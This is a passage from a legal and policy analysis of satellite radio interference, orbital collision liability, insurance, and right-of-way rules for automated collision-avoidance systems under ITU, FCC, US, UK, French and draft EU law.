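In a 2003 circular, the ITU warned that satellite designers might not systematically include the shut-off device. Section 100.202(b) of the FCC's new rules is looser than No. 22.1 because it accepts batteries and timers as well as ground commands, if they ensure "definite cessation of emissions". However, the FCC also requires applicants to certify that they can stop transmissions immediately by command, which closes much of the gap between the two rules.

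### Complaints between governments

Article 15 of the Radio Regulations sets out the procedure if State B's broadcaster loses its signal. The broadcaster gathers evidence and gives it to its administration, which contacts State A's administration. State A must acknowledge the complaint quickly, but this does not mean accepting responsibility. The administrations are supposed to cooperate with the "utmost goodwill". If that fails, State B can ask the Radiocommunication Bureau to help find the source and seek State A's cooperation, and the case can go to the Radio Regulations Board.

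Proving which satellite caused a three-second interruption is difficult. State B can compare the times of the interruptions with published ephemerides to see which satellites were near the line. But several may have been close, and only the operator's records are likely to show which one was transmitting on that frequency. Article 15 depends on State A obtaining and sharing those records.

The Board can make recommendations and put public pressure on a government, but it cannot fine an operator or award damages. It can cancel some entries in the Register under No. 13.6. In March 2026, it had before it a request to cancel the frequencies of a small satellite network called KSU_CUBESAT, according to ITU minutes. The power to cancel mainly covers frequencies that nobody is using as recorded, so it is a poor remedy for interference from a working constellation.

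Pressure on a country to stop interference can take a long time to work. Italy's neighbours have complained for well over a decade about Italian stations interfering with their broadcasts, and the Board was still considering the problem in November 2025 (ITU, 2025).

In June 2024, the Board considered complaints from Sweden, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Ukraine about interference with geostationary satellites. Measurements pointed to ground stations in the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. The Board called on Russia to stop any deliberate interference immediately, but Russia did not admit responsibility and the Board had no way to compel it. The complaints concerned signals that appeared to be deliberately aimed at the satellites, and nothing made public suggests that automation played a part.

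Software has more to do with a second dispute, although this one is more about unauthorised service than interference. Iran asked the ITU to press the United States to stop unlicensed use of Starlink in Iran. Space Intel Report reported that international regulators then asked the United States and Norway to take "immediate action". Software selects which terminals a constellation serves at each moment, but the dispute is about whether the constellation may serve a particular country, which people decide.

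States can also take disputes over the ITU treaties to binding arbitration, but a State can insist on it only if both have joined an optional protocol. No arbitration over satellite interference is publicly known. In principle, a State that breaches Article 45 owes reparation under the general law of State responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's articles, this includes lost profits if the claimant can prove them. State B may therefore have a right to compensation but no court or tribunal in which to enforce it.

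### Is lost service "damage"?

The Liability Convention would give State B a procedure for claiming compensation, but only if its loss counts as harm to people or property.

On a narrow reading, a lost signal does not count as damage. The broadcaster's dish and satellite still work once the interference stops, and a lost hour of advertising is not ordinarily considered property damage. Pedrazzi notes that the drafters mainly had physical impact in mind. Supporters of this reading can add that States already had a separate system for radio interference, which does not provide for compensation.

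The Convention can be read broadly to cover the broadcaster's loss of the use of its property, because it does not say that damage must be physical. It covers damage "caused by" a space object, which could include the effects of the object's transmissions. It also provides for restoring victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage. Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 gives this reading some support, because it treated contaminated land as damaged property, but debris had physically reached that land.

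The broad reading has a surprising consequence. Liability for damage on the ground is absolute, so State A would have to pay whenever one of its satellites cost a viewer in State B an hour of television, even if nobody had been careless. If the same satellite blocked a signal at another satellite's receiver, State B would have to prove fault:

| Effect of the interference | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
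|---|---|---|
| Dishes on the ground lose a broadcast | No claim under the Convention | Absolute liability |
| A satellite in orbit cannot receive its customers' signals | No claim under the Convention | Liability only with fault |
| An aircraft crashes because it missed a safety signal | Absolute liability | Absolute liability |
| Two satellites collide because one missed a command | Liability only with fault | Liability only with fault |

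The narrow reading is more persuasive when service is lost but nothing is damaged, because States that chose words about death, injury and property probably did not mean to accept absolute liability for every interrupted broadcast. No known decision under the Convention has settled the question.

The disagreement matters much less once interference leads to physical harm. Suppose State B's satellite is on course to hit State C's. Engineers in State B send a command to move their satellite, but a transmission from State A's satellite blocks the command, and B's and C's satellites collide. C's wrecked satellite is clearly damaged property, but it is harder to establish whether A's satellite caused the damage, since it never touched either of the others.

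C would have to show that B's satellite would have received the command and moved in time if A's satellite had not been transmitting. The main evidence would be A's beam records and B's command records. C would also have to prove fault. A may be at fault if its operator ignored an earlier complaint about the same frequency. B may be at fault if its engineers waited for the last possible contact and had no second ground station. If both contributed, a tribunal would have to divide the blame.

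A has a stronger defence if the blocking signal came from its customers' terminals on the ground. A terminal is not a space object, even if software on a satellite set the timing and frequency of its transmissions. C could argue that the satellite caused the damage by controlling the terminal in this way, but this requires an even broader reading of the Convention. C might do better to claim that A breached the ITU's rules, though C would need A's consent for a court or tribunal to hear that claim.

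A satellite that steers itself does not need a command for every manoeuvre, so a blocked command is less dangerous to it. But it still needs recent information about other spacecraft, and radio interference could delay a collision warning, as the Space-Track outage did.

### The FCC's new rules for sharing frequencies

The FCC's April order gives operators in the United States an alternative to the EPFD limits, which date from the late 1990s. It covers transmissions from satellites to the ground at 10.7 to 12.7, 17.3 to 18.6 and 19.7 to 20.2 gigahertz. Low-orbit and geostationary operators must first try in good faith to agree on how to share these frequencies. Where they have not agreed, the following limits protect the geostationary network:

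| What the rule protects | Limit on the low-orbit system |
|---|---|
| Links that adapt their data rate to conditions | At most a 3% average loss of data capacity |
| Availability of a link | At most an extra 0.1% of the time without service |
| Links that cannot adapt, such as many television broadcasts | Interference at least 10.5 decibels below the background noise for 80% of the time |
| Dishes pointed at a geostationary satellite | An avoidance angle of at least three degrees |

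An extra 0.1% of the time without service is almost nine hours a year. The FCC expects most customers to lose much less, because an operator must meet the limits for the most sensitive of 328 example links.

The FCC relied heavily on measurements by SpaceX, the only party to submit any. In five test campaigns, Starlink satellites pointed up to eight beams, instead of one, at the same area on the same frequency, and generally reduced the avoidance angle from about 10 degrees to 4. In one campaign the geostationary link lost less than about 0.7% of its capacity. In another it was unavailable for about an extra 0.05% of the time. These are useful results from working satellites, but SpaceX wanted the rules changed. Critics also pointed out that it had tested only one frequency band, had not captured a full year of rain and had placed the dish at the centre of the geostationary beam, where the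 wanted signal is strongest.

Averages can also hide short interruptions. The satellite operator Eutelsat warned that a customer could lose 13.62% of capacity for about 15 minutes a day while the long-term average stayed within the limit. The FCC replied that this scenario combined several unlikely assumptions, and that companies could discuss such risks when negotiating. That answer is reasonable for household internet, but less reassuring for a customer who needs the link at a particular moment.

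The order gives operators more of the work of predicting interference. An applicant must show by calculation that its planned number of beams, avoidance angle and power will meet the limits. It may start transmitting before the FCC approves the calculation, as long as it keeps to those settings, respects the three-degree angle and causes no harmful interference. The FCC does not require a separate test of the software that applies the settings. It also declined to set a combined limit for several constellations, saying that nobody had shown a need for one.

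The United States may do this because No. 22.5CA allows a constellation to exceed the EPFD limits on the territory of a country that agrees. The limits still apply in Canada and Mexico unless those countries also agree. A constellation may therefore need different settings for towns on either side of the border between Montana and Canada. If its software applies the American settings on the Canadian side, the United States may be in breach.

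SpaceX already had a waiver with stricter conditions. Its January 2026 licence for second-generation Starlink satellites allows up to eight beams to serve one area on the same frequency in the Ku-band, a range widely used for satellite television and internet. It also requires an avoidance angle of at least four degrees. If the FCC notifies SpaceX that it has caused harmful interference, the company must immediately return to the EPFD limits in the affected bands, and it will lose the waiver if the interference remains unresolved. SpaceX must also avoid harmful interference while raising or lowering its satellites.

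The duty to return immediately to the old limits is a good model for automated systems. It gives the software a known safe setting, and engineers can test the switch back before anyone complains. Its weakness is that it begins only after the FCC decides that SpaceX caused the interference, whereas under No. 11.42 a report with the details of the interference is enough.

Section 100.202(i) sets out what American licensees must do about interference once the FCC's Part 100 rules take effect. An operator that suffers harmful interference must first check its own network, then try to identify the outside source and record the time, duration, frequency and power. An operator suspected of causing the interference must take reasonable steps to find out whether it is responsible and, if it is, take "all measures necessary" to resolve the problem. The affected operator can ask a 24-hour FCC operations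 centre for help at any time. The current procedure is written for ground stations, and the new one also covers satellites.

These records could help a victim prove a claim, but the rule does not expressly require operators to record every automated beam choice. If a company deletes its schedules after a day and a complaint arrives after a week, the company may be unable to tell whether its satellite caused the interference. Keeping the schedules for a few months would be a simple precaution.

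### The 2027 conference

States revise the Radio Regulations at World Radiocommunication Conferences, the next of which is in 2027. The 2023 conference rejected a proposal to put a review of the EPFD limits on the 2027 agenda. Instead, it asked for technical studies, whose results will go to the 2027 conference "without any regulatory consequences". The FCC hopes that its rules will influence the discussion, but European regulators seemed willing in June 2026 to leave the limits unchanged for now, according to Space Intel Report.

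The conference is also due to consider unauthorised satellite terminals, the subject of Iran's complaint. Earlier work at the ITU covered whether States needed further measures to limit transmissions to authorised terminals, and how administrations could manage unauthorised ones on their territory. One possible measure is to require constellation operators to refuse service wherever a terminal has no licence. Operators would then have to build national permissions into the software that assigns beams, and an error in a terminal's reported position could cut off a lawful customer near a border.

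## When companies pay: national law, reimbursement and insurance

Under the Liability Convention, one government pays another, even when private companies own both satellites. A company may still have to bear the cost if the other operator sues it in a national court, if its own government demands reimbursement after paying a claim, or if it has agreed in a contract to absorb the loss itself.

### One American operator sues another

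Suppose a self-steering satellite run by a California company swerves into an $80 million satellite run by a Virginia company. Both satellites were launched from Florida and are on the US register. The Convention does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals, so the Virginia company has to rely on American law. Perry (2025) warns in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* that such victims may get nothing if national law does not help them.

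No American court is known to have ruled on a collision between satellites, and it is uncertain whether one would hear the case. Perry thinks a court could justifiably refuse, because applying national law to conduct and harm in space might amount to a claim of sovereignty, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Other scholars he cites expect American law to apply, and they seem to have the better argument. A judge who orders one American company to pay another does not claim to own an orbit, and courts have long decided cases about collisions on the high seas, which no State owns either. Article VIII of the treaty also leaves the United States with jurisdiction over both satellites.

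A federal court could hear the case if the companies were citizens of different states. A company is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. If both companies were incorporated in Delaware, as many American companies are, the case would normally go to a state court.

The court would then have to decide which state's law applies. American courts traditionally applied the law of the place where the harm occurred, but orbit has no negligence law. Many courts now apply the law of the state most closely connected with the accident and the parties. That could be California if the company's engineers set the avoidance threshold there, though the defendant might argue for Oregon if the software ran in a data centre there.

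The choice of state law could decide the outcome. If the Virginia company were 20% at fault because it had uploaded a poor ephemeris, its damages under California law would fall by 20%, to $64 million. Virginia is one of the few states where a claimant whose own negligence contributed to an accident generally recovers nothing.

The Virginia company would most likely sue for negligence. It would have to show that the California company owed it a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and thereby caused the loss. The duty should be fairly easy to establish, since any operator knows that a bad manoeuvre can wreck somebody else's satellite. It is harder to say what reasonable care requires, because no court has decided when a satellite must move or how thoroughly an operator must test its software.

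Proof that the defendant broke a safety rule would help the claimant. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking such a rule can itself count as negligence if the rule exists to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered, though some states treat a breach of an agency's rules only as evidence of negligence. Perry notes that courts have applied the doctrine to federal aviation rules after plane crashes. The FCC's requirement that operators share planned manoeuvres, once in force, would fit the doctrine fairly well, but the duty to take "all possible steps" after a conjunction warning may be too vague. Perry suggests that claimants could also rely on NASA's debris guidelines, which seems optimistic because those guidelines govern NASA's own missions. A defendant that followed every rule could still lose if a reasonable company would have taken further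 precautions.

The Virginia company might also argue for strict liability, which American law imposes on abnormally dangerous activities without proof of negligence. Perry thinks strict liability may apply to rocket launches and flights until they become common. The argument is weaker for two satellites in orbit, because the claimant chose to take part in the same activity.

The main advantage of a lawsuit over a Convention claim is access to evidence. The Virginia company could demand software settings, test reports and internal messages, and question engineers under oath. A judge can order the defendant to disclose trade secrets while limiting who sees them. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and if it deliberately destroys electronic logs, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable. The claimant may still have trouble getting military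 tracking data, which the government can withhold on national security grounds. To win, it has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true.

A foreign operator could bring a similar lawsuit against the California company instead of relying on its government to make a Convention claim. According to Perry, the operator would control its own case and could obtain an enforceable judgment, perhaps with punitive damages. But it would have to pay to litigate far from home under unfamiliar law.

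Governments are much harder to sue. Federal law lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence, but excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court applied that exception to Antarctica, which has no recognised sovereign, and the same reasoning probably covers orbit. A separate statute gives the US government immunity from lawsuits over the space-tracking information it provides. If an outage at Space-Track led to a collision, an American operator would probably have no claim against the military.

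Foreign governments are usually immune from American lawsuits over accidents in orbit, because the relevant exception requires both the wrongful act and the injury to have happened in the United States. A state-owned company selling internet service might fall under the exception for commercial activity instead. Perry doubts that governments' space activities normally qualify, but such a company would be more likely to qualify than a space agency.

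### The supplier of the avoidance software

Now suppose the California company bought its avoidance software from a supplier, and a defect in the software caused the collision. The California company also lost its own $30 million satellite.

An operator's claim against its software supplier depends mainly on their contract. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees for a set period. If the operator pays $500,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most $500,000. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses. In *Appalachian Insurance v. McDonnell Douglas* (1989), a California appeals court enforced them after a faulty rocket motor left the satellite Westar VI in a useless orbit. The insurers that had paid for the loss could not recover the money from the hardware's suppliers.

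The Virginia company never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind it. It could sue the supplier for negligence, such as failing to test the program against other self-steering satellites. It could also bring a product liability claim, under which, according to Perry, makers of spacecraft components are strictly liable for defects. But in many states a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which requires much of the same evidence as a negligence claim.

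American courts have not settled whether software is a product under product liability law, because the rules developed around physical goods. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, and in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) a federal appeals court suggested that software might be one too. The argument is stronger for a standard program sold to many operators than for a collision-avoidance service whose staff make adjustments every day. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, but it would not help a satellite company because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes.

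The supplier may also have a defence if it wrote the software for the US government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors that follow reasonably precise specifications approved by the government. Perry notes that courts disagree about whether the defence covers equipment with no military use. French law protects suppliers more broadly, because it makes the operator alone liable to outside victims of a space operation.

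Even a successful claimant may not recover every loss. Courts generally refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the claimant or damage to its property. The Virginia company can claim for its wrecked satellite, but customers who lost their images generally cannot sue the supplier. An operator whose only loss was the extra propellant it burned to avoid the faulty satellite would also have a weak claim.

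This rule could also affect the California company's claim for its own satellite. American courts usually treat damage that a defective product does to itself as economic loss, which the buyer can recover only under its contract. If the software came with the satellite, a court might regard the two as one product. If the company bought the software separately and installed it later, it could argue more convincingly that the software had damaged other property, but the contract's cap might still apply.

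### Reimbursing the government

If the California company's satellite had hit a Japanese one, Japan could have claimed compensation from the United States under the Convention. National law determines whether a government can recover such a cost from its operator. Perry lists eight countries whose laws give the State a right to reimbursement, including Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some countries also control the sale of satellites. Denmark can approve a sale on condition that the buyer agrees to reimburse the State, which would reduce the State's risk of having to pay for damage caused by the buyer's software.

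Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 requires operators to indemnify the government against claims arising from their activities, and an Act of 1986 imposes a similar duty. The 2018 Act originally allowed regulators to limit how much an operator would owe but did not require them to, so an operator could face an unlimited bill. Since February 2026, every licence under that Act has had to include a limit. Chen and colleagues give the limit for standard missions as €60 million. If a British operator's software destroyed a €100 million foreign satellite on such a mission and Britain paid the full value, the operator would owe €60 million and taxpayers would bear the other €40 million.

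Under France's Space Operations Act of 2008, the State can recover from the operator the compensation it has paid, up to a limit set in the operator's authorisation. Budget legislation puts this limit between €50 million and €70 million. The Act requires proof of fault for damage in orbit, as the Liability Convention does, although Chen and colleagues describe the operator's liability to third parties as strict. The State takes over liability for later damage within about a year of the operator completing its obligations under the authorisation. Taxpayers, rather than companies, therefore pay for claims over satellites retired decades earlier.

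American law has detailed rules for launch and re-entry. A launch company must insure against the largest third-party loss that the Federal Aviation Administration considers reasonably probable, up to about $500 million. The government may cover successful claims above the required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion before adjustment for inflation. But the insurance generally only has to last until 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket. No federal statute expressly requires an operator to insure its satellite after that or to reimburse the government for a collision.

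| After a collision three years into a mission | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the operator reimburse the State? | Yes | Yes, if the State seeks it | No express duty |
| Usual limit | €60 million for standard missions | €50 million to €70 million | None, because there is no express duty |

The US government could try to recover the money under general legal principles, perhaps by arguing that the company should bear a loss it caused, but that argument is untested. If Starlink's software were at fault for destroying a foreign satellite, American taxpayers might have to pay, and SpaceX currently has no clear duty to reimburse them.

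### The FCC's unfinished proposal

The FCC proposed to close this gap in November 2018, as part of a review of its debris rules. It asked whether satellite licensees should indemnify the United States against claims related to their satellites. Under one option, each licensee would have to sign an agreement within 30 days of receiving its licence or lose the licence. The FCC also asked whether insurers could encourage safer behaviour by offering careful operators lower premiums.

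Companies objected on several grounds. Ground Based Space Matters' *Comments Filed on FCC's Indemnification and Insurance Proposal for Satellite Operators* (2019) quotes the satellite company Orbcomm, which doubted that operators could buy insurance at reasonable rates and warned that uninsured companies might default. Orbcomm also said it was "far from clear" how anyone would assign fault for a collision. OneWeb argued that foreign companies would have to set aside money twice, once for their own governments and once for the United States.

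OneWeb's best point was that letting a foreign satellite serve American customers does not make the United States its launching State. If so, an indemnity would cover a claim that nobody could successfully bring. OneWeb also argued that claimants might treat the indemnity as evidence that the United States was a launching State. This is less convincing, because the Convention's definition of a launching State does not depend on indemnities.

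Laura Montgomery, the space lawyer who wrote the article, questioned the FCC's authority. She argued that Congress had expressly required insurance for launches but had given the FCC no comparable power over satellites. The FCC (2020) pointed to the treaties, which have the force of federal law and could expose the United States to a claim. That explains why the government might want an indemnity, but the treaties do not specify which agency may demand one. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that made the FCC's debris rules harder to defend, also strengthened Montgomery's objection.

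In April 2020 the FCC published a draft order that would have imposed the duty on all licensees. The Space Review's *The FCC takes a leadership role in combating orbital debris* reported that virtually every company opposed it. The article said that some operators might be unable to afford the extra insurance, but that few would probably move abroad because they would still need access to the American market.

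The FCC left the indemnification duty out of the order it adopted on 23 April and asked for more comments. This time it suggested making the duty a licence condition that applicants would accept when applying, which would avoid negotiating a separate agreement with each company. ARRL (2020), the American amateur radio association, replied that the duty "would seriously impair" amateur and university satellite projects. A cap or an exemption for small satellites could have met that concern without excusing the operators of the largest fleets.

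The indemnification proposal then stalled. The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024), an order on other disputes from the same review, mentions indemnification only to note that the agency had sought comments on it. The debris rules that the FCC adopted in July 2026 contain no duty to indemnify or insure, and the agency did not ask about either in its new questions about debris. It closed a separate proceeding on satellite servicing at the same time, but apparently has not formally withdrawn the indemnification proposal.

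### Why launch waivers do not reach strangers

Companies involved in a launch usually sign cross-waivers, in which each agrees to bear its own losses and not to sue the others. If the rocket explodes, neither the satellite's owner nor the launch company can sue the other. The waivers normally cover contractors and subcontractors too. US law requires them for licensed launches, because otherwise one failure could lead to lawsuits among dozens of companies, and each would need insurance against claims from all the others.

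The waivers have limits. After a 1990 launch left an Intelsat satellite in the wrong orbit, a federal appeals court rejected Intelsat's ordinary negligence claims against the rocket's maker, Martin Marietta, but allowed a claim for gross negligence to proceed. A waiver might likewise fail to protect a software supplier that knowingly hid a dangerous defect.

A waiver binds only those who agreed to it. The Virginia company has no contract with the California company, so it can still sue, even if the California company signed a waiver with its launch provider. Even if both satellites had flown on the same rocket, a waiver covering the launch would not normally apply to a collision years later.

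Operators could sign waivers for orbit too, but 100 operators would need 4,950 agreements to cover every pair. A single agreement that all of them joined would be simpler. The governments participating in the International Space Station have an agreement that waives many claims against each other and extends the waiver to their contractors and users. It works because the partners share a project and chose each other. Competing constellations have less reason to give up claims, especially if one operator considers its own software safer. A general waiver would also weaken the incentive to prevent collisions, since a careless company would no longer have to pay for damage to another company's satellite.

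### What insurers cover

An operator can insure its own satellite and buy third-party insurance for what it may owe others. Most published figures are for the first kind or combine the two. Chen and colleagues report that insurers lost about $800 million in 2023–24, their largest losses in more than two decades, after the communications satellites ViaSat-3 and Inmarsat-6 F2 failed. Launch premiums rose sharply. The loss of another communications satellite, SpainSat NG2, in late 2025 led to claims of about $400 million. In China, a group of insurers formed in March 2025 provided $1.5 billion of cover in its first year.

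Those figures are little help in assessing collision liability in low orbit. There appears to be no official count of how many satellites there have third-party cover, or at what limits. Chen and colleagues say only that such cover is small compared with the value of the satellites. Britain's €60 million limit is a rough guide to how much a standard mission may need, but FCC rules do not require third-party insurance for satellites in orbit, so Starlink satellites can operate without it under American law. SpaceX may have bought cover voluntarily or may be able to pay large claims from its own funds. A start-up with three satellites may not be able to do either.

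Policies are private contracts, so there is also little public information about how they treat avoidance software. Insurance on a satellite usually covers any cause of loss that the policy does not exclude. It may therefore cover a programming error, unless the policy excludes software failures or defects the operator already knew about. Third-party insurance, by contrast, pays only if the operator is legally liable, so the insurer owes the victim nothing if nobody can prove fault.

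Clauses on cyber risk could also decide whether insurance covers a software failure. In 2020, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began requiring policies to state clearly whether they cover cyber losses, including those from accidental errors. A clause that excludes only malicious acts would leave a programming mistake covered, but one that excludes any computer error could remove cover for a bad autonomous manoeuvre.

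Insurers also have to consider that one defect can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a policy pays up to €60 million per occurrence, and a faulty update causes three collisions costing €50 million each. If the update counts as one occurrence, the insurer pays at most €60 million of the €150 million. If each collision counts as a separate occurrence, the insurer may owe the full €150 million, unless the policy also has an annual limit.

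Chen and colleagues blame poor communication between insurers and operators for moral hazard in manoeuvre decisions, where an insured company may take more risks because someone else will pay. For example, an operator could save propellant by raising its avoidance threshold after buying the policy. An insurer could require notice of such changes, but it would need engineers who understood the software to assess the changes.

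An operator worried about being hit can depend more on insurance for its own satellite than on the other company's third-party cover. Insurance on the satellite can pay without proof of fault, and even if nobody identifies the object that caused the damage. After paying, the insurer normally takes over the operator's right to sue whoever was responsible, unless the operator has waived it.

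## Traffic rules that could define careful conduct

If fault means falling below a standard of care, a claims commission needs a standard to apply, and the Liability Convention does not provide one. The commission would have to look to guidelines, technical standards and industry codes written for other purposes. These documents are fairly consistent that operators should screen for conjunctions and share their plans, but they give much less guidance on which of two working satellites should move.

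### UN guidelines, ISO standards and industry codes

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities in June 2019. Members adopted them by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China all accepted them. Under Guideline B.4, which covers conjunctions, operators should check their current and planned paths for possible collisions throughout controlled flight, work out the risk, and decide whether to change course, coordinating with others where appropriate. Other guidelines recommend up-to-date contact details and better sharing of orbital data.

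The guidelines set no probability threshold, no deadline and no order of priority between satellites. They do not mention manoeuvres chosen by software, but a program that changed a satellite's path without checking the new one against other traffic would fall short of B.4. According to their preamble, they are voluntary and create no new legal obligations. Even so, the United States cited them in 2022 when it defended its conduct after China complained about Starlink.

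ISO 19389, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the format of conjunction data messages. The 2014 version has a field for whether each object can manoeuvre, but none for whether software will make the decision. ISO/TR 16158 explains how to find close approaches, estimate the probability of collision and plan an avoidance manoeuvre. As an ISO technical report, it offers information and imposes no requirements. It also warns that every assessment method produces false alarms or misses real dangers. This warning would help a defendant accused of using the wrong formula.

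ISO's main debris standard, ISO 24113, contains requirements, mostly on preventing break-ups and disposing of old satellites. ISO cannot enforce them, so they bind a company only if a law, licence or contract incorporates them, as contracts for European government missions often do.

Companies have also written their own codes. Iridium, OneWeb and SpaceX published a joint guide to orbital safety in 2022, a year after OneWeb and SpaceX argued in public over Starlink-1546. The guide encourages operators to share ephemerides that include planned manoeuvres. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, went further in the 2023 version of its best practices, which sorted spacecraft by their ability to manoeuvre, with a separate class for those with automated collision avoidance, and generally asked the more capable of two approaching spacecraft to move. Nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring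 such a code, but a company that has publicly endorsed a practice will find it hard to argue after a collision that the practice was unreasonable.

### The EU Space Act

The European Union may turn several of these practices into law. The European Commission proposed a Space Act in June 2025, and member states' governments have been revising it in the Council. The compromise text of 30 March (Council of the EU, 2026) would require any EU operator's spacecraft that climbs above 400 kilometres to be able to manoeuvre. EU operators would have to subscribe to the Union's free collision-avoidance service and send it ephemerides with their uncertainties. Their ground systems would have to be able to produce a daily forecast that includes planned manoeuvres.

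Article 65a applies when the service issues a serious alert about two satellites that can both manoeuvre. The manoeuvre must take "utmost account" of crewed vehicles and must not create unreasonable risks of new conjunctions. It must also reduce the risk to at most a tenth of the alert threshold, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would allow a remaining risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. The two operators first try to agree on a plan with the service's help. If they fail, the service recommends one. If one operator does not subscribe to the service, the service tries to contact that operator and, if it gets no answer, advises only the subscriber.

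*Sustainability in Orbit*, an analysis by the law firm E+H, calls this procedure the first binding "rules of the road" for orbit under EU law. That slightly overstates it, because although operators would have a binding duty to seek agreement, the article does not specify which satellite moves, and the procedure ends in a recommendation. European standards bodies would set the priorities later, considering factors such as crew, membership of a constellation, manoeuvring capacity, the satellite's age and the importance of its mission. These factors can conflict, for example when an old satellite on a critical mission has plenty of propellant. E+H also see a practical weakness in the procedure's reliance on reaching foreign operators that have not registered.

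The draft encourages automation. Operators of constellations of 100 or more satellites would have to design them so that automated processes can be part of collision avoidance. Servicing craft, which approach other satellites to repair or refuel them, would have to assess the risk of hitting those satellites in real time and be able to dodge autonomously. Their operators would normally have to test the system in orbit before the first job. The draft requires no such test for constellations, although a large constellation makes far more autonomous decisions than a servicing craft.

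The penalties could be much heavier than the FCC's. If the Commission cannot work out what an operator gained from a breach, it could impose a fine of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. On DISH's 2022 revenue, the maximum would be about $334 million, compared with the $150,000 the company paid for leaving EchoStar-7 too low.

In early December 2026 the Act was still a draft. The Council's lawyers had concluded in January that the collision-avoidance provisions had a proper basis in the EU treaties but had doubts about other parts, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*. Governments had still not settled the Act's scope or its treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses in May, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The Cypriot minister chairing the talks admitted there was "still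 a great deal of work to do" (Agence Europe's *member states note progress on space act*). The European Parliament's industry committee then adopted its position by 72 votes to one and backed negotiations with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, a claimant can cite the Act only as a sign of what European lawmakers consider reasonable.

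### Why orbit has no right-of-way rule

At sea, when two powered ships are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and the other holds its course. Aircraft have similar rules. *Establishing Order in Orbit* (Ginn, 2024) likens space traffic to a road full of speeding cars with no laws, signs or police.

The maritime rule for crossing vessels would be hard to apply in orbit because it relies on two crews who can see each other and steer. Most objects in the catalogue cannot manoeuvre. Satellites approach each other at several kilometres per second, so operators have to decide hours ahead from predictions, and two tracking services may disagree about whether there is a dangerous conjunction at all. Geometry is a smaller problem. When two satellites cross at an angle, one approaches from the other's right, so a version of the rule would often identify which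 one should give way.

Orbits also have no rule-making body with authority comparable to that of the International Maritime Organization for ships or the International Civil Aviation Organization for aircraft. The UN space committee works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal, and States with military satellites have reasons to avoid any duty to explain those satellites' movements. Ginn would prefer a worldwide system but considers gradual growth from national law and non-binding rules more realistic.

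### Who should move?

Suppose a ten-year-old weather satellite, whose controllers need a day to plan a manoeuvre, is due to pass close to a new satellite from an automated constellation. It seems obvious that the new one should move, and three different rules support that answer: the more manoeuvrable craft moves, the newcomer moves, or the automated fleet moves. They come apart with other pairs:

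| Pair | More manoeuvrable craft moves | Newcomer moves | Automated fleet moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weather satellite and new automated satellite | The new one | The new one | The new one |
| Old satellite with thrusters and new one without | The old one | The new one, which cannot | No answer if people control both |
| Similar satellites from two automated constellations | No answer | Depends on what counts as new | Both |

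A satellite's manoeuvrability depends on how much warning it has. A satellite with a weak electric thruster might need about 17 minutes to change its speed by one centimetre per second. With 12 hours' notice it can easily shift its position by a kilometre, but with one hour's notice it can shift less than 200 metres, even if it thrusts the whole time. A satellite with a powerful engine but little propellant could make the late manoeuvre, though using it for the early one would be wasteful. A rule that the more manoeuvrable satellite must move also gives most of the work to companies that paid for good thrusters, and gives every company a reason to understate what its satellites can do.

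Applying the newcomer rule to whole constellations would come close to letting the first arrival reserve an altitude, which no State may do. The rule also produces odd results if it applies to individual satellites, because operators keep replacing them. If a Starlink satellite launched in 2027 meets a Thousand Sails satellite launched in 2025, the Starlink satellite is newer but belongs to the older constellation. Starlink's operator would want the rule to apply to constellations, and the Thousand Sails operator would want it to apply to satellites, so that the other company had to move.

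A rule requiring the automated fleet to move is attractive because that fleet can respond at any hour. But if both fleets are automated, the rule makes both satellites move, and they may steer into each other. An operator could also avoid the duty by paying someone to click "approve" on every manoeuvre. Other operators would need to know which fleets are really automated, and Ormsbee proposes that American regulators use licences to make companies disclose this. He also wants automated systems to consult each other directly, since the consultations in the Outer Space Treaty depend on people having time to talk.

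When satellites from two automated fleets might collide, having both programs select the same satellite to move matters more than which one they select. An arbitrary tie-breaker, such as taking turns, would be safer than a sensible principle that the two companies interpret differently.

### The NASA–SpaceX agreement

Under a March 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way, either autonomously or on command, and NASA's spacecraft hold their course unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. The exception covers cases such as a Starlink satellite that has lost its thrusters. The agreement's stated aim is to stop the two sides from manoeuvring into each other.

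This arrangement suits both parties because NASA has a few expensive spacecraft whose work it would rather not interrupt, while SpaceX has thousands of cheaper satellites that routinely maneuver to avoid collisions. They also answer to the same government and can reach each other quickly.

Few other pairs of operators are so well matched. In many pairs, neither side would volunteer to do all the moving, since it uses propellant and interrupts service. Two constellations of similar size would have to bargain over every detail, possibly despite political differences. If 70 operators each wanted a separate agreement with every other, they would need 2,415 agreements.

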